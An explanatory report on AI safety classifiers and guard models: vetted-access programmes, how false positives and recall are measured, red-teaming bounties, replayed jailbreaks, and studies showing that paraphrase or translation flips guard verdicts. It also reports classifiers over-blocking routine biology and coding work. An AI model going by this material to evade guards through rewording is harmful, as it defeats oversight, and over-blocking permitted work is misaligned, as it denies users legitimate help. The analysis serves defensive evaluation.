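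Graham Helton, a security researcher, described a similar block that spring in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, which reproduces the notice. The notice suggested editing the message, starting a new session or manually switching to the older Claude Sonnet 4, and it linked to a form for professional users. A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work but not for writing ransomware, though Helton doubted that any firm technical control enforced that limit.

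Other users had more trouble reaching the form. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become nearly unusable. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process yet. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it to large business customers first.

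Blocks were broadest for biology users. In the first days after Fable's launch, Silicon Canals reported that the classifier was sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to Opus 4.8. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, said the company had expected to block some harmless requests and was working to block fewer.

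Anthropic defended the initial breadth of its classifier by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better one would have delayed Fable. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, but it is weaker when applied to professional biologists, who gained little from the August update.

Wrongly flagging a request can also cost the customer money. Anthropic charges API customers for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those flagged by its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers. The company says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that false positives are lowest in these categories. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage. If a request is blocked midway through an answer, the customer pays for the text already written, and separately for any answer from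 Opus.

### Letting vetted users through

By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after staff manually checked each organisation's legitimacy and information security. In April 2026, it gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave security teams Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

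Anthropic merged the two on 6 October 2026. In its announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it acknowledged that safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos. The details in the table come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
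| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

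The evidence Anthropic requests addresses the problem of forged permission letters. A penetration-testing firm can, for example, cite an industry accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without such proof must meet other requirements, including having been in business for at least a year and employing two certified testers. Anthropic prefers links to registries it can check, and says a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

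Security controls matter as much as identity checks, because someone who stole a vetted tester's login could ask for exploits without disguising the request. Anthropic therefore requires stronger login protection, background checks and devices that the organisation controls in the higher tiers. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require logins that resist phishing and will no longer allow members to use API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect.

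Even for approved members, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in all tiers, and it warns that permitted work may be blocked by mistake. Members also need separate approval before using the models for clients, which adds a step for testing firms because all their work is for clients.

The rules exclude some honest people, such as independent penetration testers, who can get Defense Access but cannot apply as individuals for the tier that covers penetration testing. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government takes part in reviewing every Specialized Access application, so testers at a foreign electricity company may depend on the judgement of US officials.

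Access appears to have large benefits. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to a Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners and does not show how many flaws they would have found with a weaker model.

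### Access for biologists, and other developers' programmes

Biologists have a separate route through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer biology restrictions but keeps the other safeguards in place. The company developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by 1 September. By November it was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2.

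OpenAI also offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, and requires a service agreement. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

OpenAI has a programme for security professionals called Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a members-only model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software. Anthropic's November comparison includes a newer GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI has continued to make specialised versions. George Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied to Anthropic's in September, calls the two programmes similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For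 Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

Park reports that Google gave organisations in its Fairwind Program access to Gemini 4 Argon before the general release. Early access lets these defenders fix some flaws before attackers have the same model, but the advantage shrinks after the release. An exemption from a classifier, by contrast, lasts as long as the developer allows it.

### Thirty days of records

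Exempted users face fewer live checks, so the developer relies more on finding misuse afterwards. For this reason, Anthropic requires data retention throughout the Cyber Verification Program. Ordinary Fable users are subject to the 30-day rule that Anthropic introduced at launch, which also covers traffic from other companies' platforms.

Anthropic said it would not train new models on this data, would log every time an employee looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wanted the data to help it catch misuse and identify false positives. But a hospital or bank may have promised its own clients that no outside company will keep their data, and such customers could previously arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing.

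In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a way to keep the monitoring without holding the data. The customer stores the records on cloud systems it controls, and automated checks run there. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, and those who already have this exemption can keep it in the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic can therefore be least able to examine the past requests of some of the users who face the fewest live blocks. Anthropic has checked who these users are, but that gives little protection if an approved employee turns dishonest.

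## How is a classifier's performance measured?

A classifier can miss restricted requests or flag harmless ones, so no single number describes how well it performs. Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is almost useless because restricted requests are rare. If 10 requests in a million are restricted, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.999% of the time. Developers report several other measures instead.

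### Recall, precision and flag rate

The usual measures combine four counts: restricted requests flagged (true positives, TP) or missed (false negatives, FN), and harmless requests flagged (false positives, FP) or let through (true negatives, TN).

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

flag rate = (TP + FP) / all requests

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of restricted requests that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

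Suppose a million requests include 10 restricted ones, and three classifiers each flag 0.05% of the total, or 500 requests.

| Recall | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 490.5 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 495 | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |

All three classifiers have the same flag rate, although one catches no restricted requests. When restricted requests are this rare, the flag rate is a good guide to how often a classifier flags harmless users' requests, but it doesn't measure what share of restricted requests the classifier catches.

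Even for the classifier with 95% recall, about 98% of flags are wrong. Perfect recall would raise its precision only to 2%, because there are 500 flags and only 10 restricted requests. This may be acceptable if flagged requests are answered by a weaker model, but it would be unacceptable if the developer closed an account after every flag.

Recall is very hard to measure on live traffic. With the best classifier in the table, only about one in two million unflagged requests is harmful, so reviewers would have to read about two million of them, on average, to find one miss. Developers therefore measure recall on requests they already know are harmful.

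For Claude Opus 5's cyber classifier, Anthropic compiled examples in each harmful category and defined overall recall as the share of all these examples that the classifier flagged. This figure can hide low recall in a single category. If a classifier caught 99% of 900 ransomware requests but only half of 100 requests about sabotaging power systems, its overall recall would still be 94%. The result also applies only to requests like those in the collection, and the classifier might classify a reworded request differently.

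### Which harmless requests?

False-positive rates depend just as heavily on the test set. According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic tested the model on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With its classifiers active, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these prompts through the API and 0.49% in the chat app. These figures count refusals, so they presumably leave out harmless prompts that the system passed to Opus 4.8, which then answered them.

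A small test on the website seconds0 in June 2026 produced very different results. The tester asked Fable 5 a set of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 blocked none. Fable 5 blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology.

Neither the 36% nor the 0.01% is a general false-positive rate. The tester who found the 36% deliberately chose several subjects close to the restricted area, and a test with more philosophy and less biology would have given a lower figure. The results by subject are still informative, because an average over ordinary chat hides differences between subjects. A false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean that everyone has one in a thousand harmless requests blocked, or that the 1% of users who ask about biology have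 one in ten blocked and nobody else has any blocked. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers affected refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

A classifier's measured error rate also depends on what the developer counts as a mistake. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", but also says that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses out of caution. Under that definition, a harmless request blocked out of caution is not a false positive. The high-school biology questions might not have counted as false positives either, since Anthropic had chosen to block most biology requests at launch, though a student who wanted help with homework would probably consider the block a mistake.

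Measuring performance on real traffic also requires deciding which requests are harmless. To compare how often Opus 5 and Fable 5 blocked defensive coding, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from older Opus models and had a language model judge whether each session was purely defensive. A language model can grade far more sessions than people could read, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. For its test on searches for software flaws, Anthropic drew the sample from its monitoring probes. If those probes tend to miss one kind of search, the sample will contain too little of it.

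### Calibrating on WildChat

Any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything. To compare classifiers fairly, researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flags the same share of ordinary conversations, then compare how many attacks each one catches. Cunningham and colleagues took their ordinary conversations from WildChat and usually chose a flag rate of 0.1%. With 100,000 conversations, for example, they would set the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score.

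This procedure requires no labeling of the conversations, but it treats nearly all of WildChat as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues call the 0.1% a flag rate in some places and a refusal rate or a false-positive rate in others. These rates are nearly equal only if restricted requests are much rarer than one in a thousand.

WildChat users may also ask about different things than the developer's own users do. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and those classifiers then flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic.

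### Recording verdicts without enforcing them

In a shadow deployment, the classifier runs on live traffic, and the developer records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. If the classifier would have blocked a nurse's question about potassium, the nurse still gets the normal answer, and the developer learns about the mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. A month of real use is much better evidence of how often a classifier will inconvenience users than a collection of old conversations. However, users in a shadow deployment don't find out when the classifier flags them. Once the developer enforces the verdicts, some users will rephrase and try again and others will go elsewhere, so the flag rate may change.

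The researchers' own table includes a newer version of the 2025 design that flagged far less than the 0.38% Sharma and colleagues reported for the 2025 system. The researchers still compare the 0.05% with that 0.38%, which suggests that flags fell by a factor of almost eight.

| System | Share of production traffic |
|---|---|
| 2025 system, as Sharma and colleagues measured it | 0.38% extra refusals |
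| Cunningham and colleagues' version of the 2025 design | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 0.050% |

The final system's flag rate is only about a third lower than 0.073%, and it is higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade. Its clear advantage over those two is that it needs much less computation.

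Several differences in method could explain why one design has two such different figures:

- Sharma and colleagues allowed many more false positives when they set the thresholds, including up to 5% on single WildChat requests. Cunningham and colleagues allowed 0.1%. This is probably a large part of the explanation.
- Sharma and colleagues sampled 5,000 conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report a share of queries. If a conversation counted as refused whenever the system blocked any message in it, a rate of 0.073% per query would become 0.38% per conversation at about five queries each.
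- The 0.38% is an increase over the refusals that the unguarded model already made, and the 0.073% is a total for the classifiers.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. An increase of 0.38% in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals, and random variation in a sample of that size gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.55%. The difference in subject matter should have had the opposite effect, because the system with the 0.38% increase covered only chemical weapons, while the later version also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

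The figures in the later table may not be strictly comparable with each other either. Cunningham and colleagues' chart of the same four systems uses refusals from the first week after deployment, but in the text they attribute the 0.05% to the month-long shadow deployment.

### Queries and sessions

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That sounds a hundred times worse than 0.05% of queries, but one session can contain many queries. If a classifier flags each query independently with probability *q*, the chance that it interrupts a session of *n* queries is

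1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 0.05%, the classifier would interrupt 0.5% of sessions with 10 queries, 4.9% of those with 100, and 39% of those with 1,000. A rate per session is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many queries the sessions contain, especially when some users send one question and others leave an agent running all night.

Real flags are not independent, because some users trigger the classifier far more often than others. A virology student, for example, may trigger it ten times in an afternoon. If flags always came ten to a session, a classifier that flagged 0.05% of queries would interrupt only 0.5% of 100-query sessions. The two published figures also describe classifiers with different scopes. Fable 5's classifier covered most biology as well as cybersecurity, while the December 2025 system covered only requests for help with weapons.

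The figure of under 5% includes sessions that Fable 5's classifiers were right to interrupt (The Hacker News, 2026), so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions they interrupted by mistake.

### Interruptions during ordinary coding tests

Coding benchmarks can also show how often classifiers interrupt legitimate work, because every model gets the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical command-line tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal. In those cases, Opus 4.8 finished the task.

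Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts but lowered the average score by only 3.7 points, because Opus 4.8 could complete many of the tasks itself. A small difference in scores therefore doesn't show that interruptions were rare. If the whole difference came from the interrupted attempts, Fable 5 lost about 18 points on those (3.7 ÷ 0.209). With a few hundred attempts per model, however, some of the difference could be chance.

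Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, where the model fixes problems in existing software. Programmers could reasonably conclude that the safeguards hardly matter for their work, while system administrators who look at Terminal-Bench might conclude that the safeguards matter a lot for theirs.

Anthropic did not report a Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, a test in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled binary and documentation. The cyber classifiers block this kind of work. The task is a fair test of programming skill, but blocking it would not count as a false positive because the block would follow the written rules.

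### What zero on a hacking test means

Fable 5 scored zero on Anthropic's offensive cyber benchmarks, even though the model is very good at hacking without its safeguards. This is strong evidence that the classifiers recognise openly offensive work.

On ExploitBench, Anthropic reports that the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a recall of 99.3%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. Recall is the same whether a flag comes on the first turn or the hundredth, so for long tasks it also helps to know how much useful work the model did before the classifier stopped it.

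But in a benchmark, the model gets a vulnerable program and explicit instructions to write an exploit, whereas a criminal who expects to be blocked has good reason to be less direct. A score of zero therefore shows that the classifiers stop people who state their aims openly, but they may not stop people who hide them.

The score of zero also doesn't measure false positives, because a system that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the same score.

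### Replaying old attacks

Developers test classifiers against disguised requests by replaying past jailbreak attempts and measuring the attack success rate, the share of attempts that still obtain harmful help. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges, all from people whose attempts had never been in the classifiers' training data. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best version of the probe.

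The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was answering. A user might already have read something useful by then, and they acknowledge that this method may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

Many recorded attacks would fail even without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample from their red-teaming programme against a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because people trying to get past the classifiers had altered their questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. The attack success rates of 14% with trained refusals alone and 0.5% with the full classifier system are therefore best compared with 16%, not 100%.

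For another test, the same researchers removed every prompt that failed to get harmful answers from an unguarded model and used a looser standard for success. A Claude model without classifiers then let through 86% of attempts. The difference between 14% and 86% comes mostly from how the researchers chose and graded the attacks, so comparing attack success rates from two different collections of attacks is a poor way to judge which system is safer.

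Replaying recorded attacks takes little effort and is repeatable, so it is useful for checking each new version of a classifier, but the attacks can't adapt to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on automated tests may end up with a classifier that does well on those tests and poorly elsewhere, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people.

### Scoring human red-teamers

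Red-teaming for universal jailbreaks tests whether a single method works across many questions. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. They offered up to $35,000, depending on how many of the questions the method worked on.

A model without safeguards first answers each question, and a language model turns the important points in its answers into a rubric. Another language model then counts how many of those points appear in the participant's answer. The participant's answer passes if it gets at least half the score of the model without safeguards.

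For the supermarket's recipe assistant, the eight questions might each ask for a review of a different film. Suppose the unguarded assistant's review of one film earns 10 points for details such as the plot, the acting and the ending. A participant who gets the guarded assistant to provide five of those details passes on that film. If the same method passes on more than five of the eight films, it meets Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a high-risk vulnerability.

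Requiring half the points may be too strict or too lenient. Half a film review is still fairly useful, but half the instructions for a complicated laboratory procedure may be worthless to a beginner, while an expert may need only one missing detail. In the 2025 programme, which had ten questions, nine reports passed on more than six questions when answers needed half the unguarded model's detail, but none passed on more than five when they needed all of it.

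The grading can also overstate how useful an answer is. Sharma and colleagues found that very long answers could gain points just for their length, and that their rubrics did not reliably separate ordinary scientific knowledge from information that would help someone do harm. They concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

To compare systems that received different amounts of testing, Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries:

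discovery rate = high-risk vulnerabilities ÷ thousands of red-teaming queries.

Testers of one version of the 2025 design found 13 vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand queries. These figures exclude participants for whom the classifier refused 5% of queries or fewer, because some people might have been using the free access for something other than testing.

These rates are imprecise because so few vulnerabilities were found. The final system's rate of 0.005 comes from one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If discoveries happened at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028, a range that includes the older design's 0.0187. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through testing, so the systems were not all tested under exactly the same conditions.

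The rate also counts skilled and careless attempts equally, so thousands of poor attempts can make a system look more secure without testing it very hard. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also report how many hours each discovery took, as estimated by the participants.

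## Does ordinary rewording change a classifier's verdict?

Two recent studies found very different effects of innocent rewording on classifiers' verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded the answers that guard models were judging and reported average label flip rates of about 28% to 51%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, reworded the instructions that people give to AI agents. Rewording in English had almost no effect beyond the guards' usual inconsistency, but translation had a larger effect.

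The studies measure different things, and the higher figures are less alarming than they look.

### Rewording the model's answer

Pinneri and Louizos tested three families of open guard models, each in two sizes: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard reads a chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that it is safe. A score below 0.5 counts as "unsafe".

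The researchers took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research, and had a small language model answer them. The same model paraphrased each answer several times and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict. The researchers reported this rate separately for three groups of answers, based on the original answer's score.

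| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

A small change in score is enough to cross 0.5 in the ambiguous group, so flips there are unsurprising. Flips in the confidently unsafe group are more worrying, because the guard lets through a reworded version of an answer it would block with high confidence.

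The average flip rate weights the three groups equally, no matter how many answers each contains. For the larger Llama Guard, it is (50 + 83.3 + 0.25) / 3, or 44.5%. But if 980 of 1,000 answers were confidently safe and the other two groups had 10 answers each, only about 16 answers would flip, or 1.6% of the total.

Pinneri and Louizos do not report group sizes, but their percentages suggest that the confidently unsafe groups were very small. The simplest fractions that match are 5 of 14 answers for the smaller Granite Guardian, 7 of 18 for the larger ShieldGemma and 17 of 32 for the smaller one. If 5 of 14 answers flipped, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. Confident verdicts can therefore flip, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the guards.

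Another of the researchers' experiments shows how misleading the average can be. Temperature scaling corrects overconfident scores by dividing every logit by the same number. Dividing by 5 turns a score of 0.10 into 0.39 and a score of 0.90 into 0.61. No score crosses 0.5, so no verdict changes. But the larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate still fell from 29.8% to 1.1%, only because answers had moved from one group to another.

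Splitting the answers at 0.5 avoids this problem. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 59% to 80% of the answers that the guards rated unsafe, and for 0.5% to 4.3% of those they rated safe. Part of this difference may come from selection. If a guard rates most answers safe, some of the few it rates unsafe will have received that rating because of unlucky wording, and almost any paraphrase will bring the score back up. The guard is still inconsistent in those cases, but the paraphrase corrects a wrong verdict on the original.

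Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. When the researchers tested their checking model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough to count as paraphrases. Accepting only its most confident decisions raised this to 92%, but the model then missed more than 90% of the true paraphrases. In one published example, rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised Llama Guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so a different verdict might be reasonable.

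To avoid relying on the checking model, the researchers also used a set of refusals that people had written and checked. The larger Llama Guard gave every wording an average score above 0.95. But in at least one conversation, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" scored 0.98 lower than a standard refusal. Large errors on genuine paraphrases seem rare, but they do happen.

### Rewording the instruction to an agent

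Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied guards for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking software to carry out tasks. Before each action, the guard reads the user's instruction, the record of what the agent has done so far and the proposed action, then decides whether to allow it. The researchers used 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks based on 58 instructions.

They reworded only the user's instruction. If someone asks for the highest-rated hotel in Paris and the agent tries to look up hotel ratings, the action is equally safe however the person worded the question. Any change in verdict must therefore come from the new wording or from randomness in the guard.

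To measure the randomness, the researchers included a placebo version that differed from the original only in its spaces. They then calculated

adjusted flip rate = flip rate for the rewording − flip rate for the placebo.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts when a person had reworded the instruction, but it also changed 12.7% when only the spaces changed. Without this placebo, the whole 14.9% would have looked like an effect of rewording.

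Each instruction had six reworded English versions. One contained typing errors, a person wrote another, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other four in different styles, such as terse or casual. Averaged over the six versions, every general-purpose model used as a guard had an adjusted flip rate of at most 1.4 percentage points. Two guards built for agents were less stable, with rates of 3.5 points for ShieldAgent and 1.8 for AgentDoG.

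A particular style can affect a classifier's error rate even when the average effect of rewording is small. Polite, wordy instructions lowered the false-positive rate of one small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, by 4.8 points but raised it by 3.0 points for another, Qwen 3.5 9B.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate of the 19 guards and hardly ever changed a verdict. But when the researchers withheld the user's instruction, it gave the same verdicts on all 3,660 comparisons. It was evidently judging each step from the agent's record and the proposed action, so rewording the instruction could not affect it. Its consistency is useful in practice, but it is not evidence that Gemini recognises two wordings as equivalent.

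### Translating the instruction

Translation changed more verdicts than English rewording did. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The rates were higher for languages with less text available for training, although Amharic's distinct script may also add to the difficulty. ShieldAgent was the least stable, changing 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili before adjustment.

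Guards of different sizes tended to make different kinds of errors. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more safe actions. Nemotron 3.5 30B, for example, wrongly blocked 34% of safe steps in English and 39% in Amharic. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters clearly lost recall. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe steps in English and 47% in Amharic.

Flips can also correct mistakes. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of safe steps in English and 36% in German, and caught about the same share of unsafe steps in both. A flip rate measures only how stable a guard is, so the developer has to check false positives and false negatives separately to see who gains or loses.

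The changes were also concentrated in a few instructions. TS-Guard, another guard built for agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the instructions were in Turkish, but on the request for a hotel in Paris, the share of steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. A Turkish user making that request would have found the agent almost unusable, though most others would have noticed little. Because the study used only 58 instructions, a different selection could have given noticeably different averages.

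The researchers also translated the instruction but left the agent's notes in English, a mismatch that might not occur in real use. These notes often restated the original request. TS-Guard changed more verdicts when they did, which suggests that the mismatch contributed to the changes. AgentDoG changed more when they did not, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. The classifiers might change fewer verdicts if the agent took its notes in Turkish, but the study did not test this.

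Language matters more directly when the guard judges the translated text itself. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guards on toxic prompts in many languages by F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 |
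| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 |

WildGuard scores highest of the three in English but is close to useless in Arabic. The other two lose much less, so a large drop is avoidable. A guard does not need to be large to avoid it. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) trained a guard with only 0.8 billion parameters on about a million conversations in 17 languages. The guard scored 83.1 across those languages, compared with 78.1 for the best older guard they tested.

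### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The most important difference is that Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text the guard was judging, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded background information, which a guard can partly or completely ignore. The guards also differ in age, since Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma all date from 2024, while many of the agent guards appeared in 2026.

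The two studies also count flips differently. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report how often one particular rewording changes the verdict, whereas Pinneri and Louizos count an answer as flipped if any paraphrase in the set changes it. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the chance of at least one flip among 15 would be

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%.

The same guard could truthfully be described as having a flip rate of 5% or 54%.

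Six English rewordings each changed between 2.4% and 7.1% of ShieldAgent's verdicts, including noise. The share of steps with at least one flip must therefore be between 7.1%, if the same steps flipped every time, and 30.6%, the sum of the six rates, if different steps flipped each time. The any-paraphrase rule could thus make ShieldAgent look about as unstable as some of the older guards.

The rate for a single rewording matters more for ordinary users, while the rate for a whole set of rewordings matters more for someone who keeps rephrasing a blocked request.

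### Training a guard to agree with itself

Sharma and colleagues dealt with rewording by giving every version of a training example the same label. Pinneri and Louizos used consistency training, which needs no labels. The guard scores all the paraphrases of an answer, the researchers calculate a common target from those scores, and training moves each score towards the target. The loss is the average distance from it:

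loss = (|*p*₁ − *T*| + |*p*₂ − *T*| + … + |*p*ₙ − *T*|) / *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the scores of the *n* paraphrases and *T* is the target.

The choice of target matters because it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which one is right. Suppose five paraphrases have safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.37, well above the three lowest scores. Training towards the mean would lower the two high scores, but it would also train the guard to rate the other three wordings as safer. Training towards the median, 0.15, would also lower the two high scores but would raise the others by at most 0.05.

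Pinneri and Louizos preferred a target that depends on which way the scores are skewed. They first convert the scores to logits, which here are −2.20, −1.99, −1.73, 0.41 and 2.20. They then compare the middle value with the quartiles, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way through the list:

skew = (upper quartile + lower quartile − 2 × median) / (upper quartile − lower quartile)

= (0.41 − 1.99 + 3.46) / (0.41 + 1.99) = 0.78

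A clearly positive result means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. The researchers then use the lower quartile as the target, which is 0.12 in this example. If a few paraphrases look much less safe than the rest, they use the upper quartile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, they use the 40th percentile.

Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upwards until some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe. A guard that rates every answer safe has a flip rate of zero, even if many of those answers are unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe, fell slightly after training towards the mean or the median, but rose for five of the six guards with the skew-aware target.

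| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flip rate, answers rated unsafe | Flip rate, answers rated safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
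| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |

The average flip rate fell for every guard, but flips among answers rated safe became more common for five of the six. Most answers were probably rated safe, so the total number of flips may have fallen much less than the average, or even risen. If the larger Llama Guard rated 5% of answers unsafe both before and after training, its overall flip rate would have risen from 3.5% to 4.0%. ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell sharply, but it was still wrong about half the time.

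Consistency on familiar kinds of paraphrase carried over only partly to four styles that were not in the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates (three groups for each guard), 14 fell and 4 rose. Three of the increases were among confidently safe answers: from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

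A guard's verdicts can also be consistent because they depend too little on the text being judged. Lenin and colleagues tested their streaming guard on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. After ordinary training, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so training had rarely required it to use the rest of the answer. Such a guard's verdict would have changed little if an answer were reworded, or even if a safe answer were replaced with a dangerous one.

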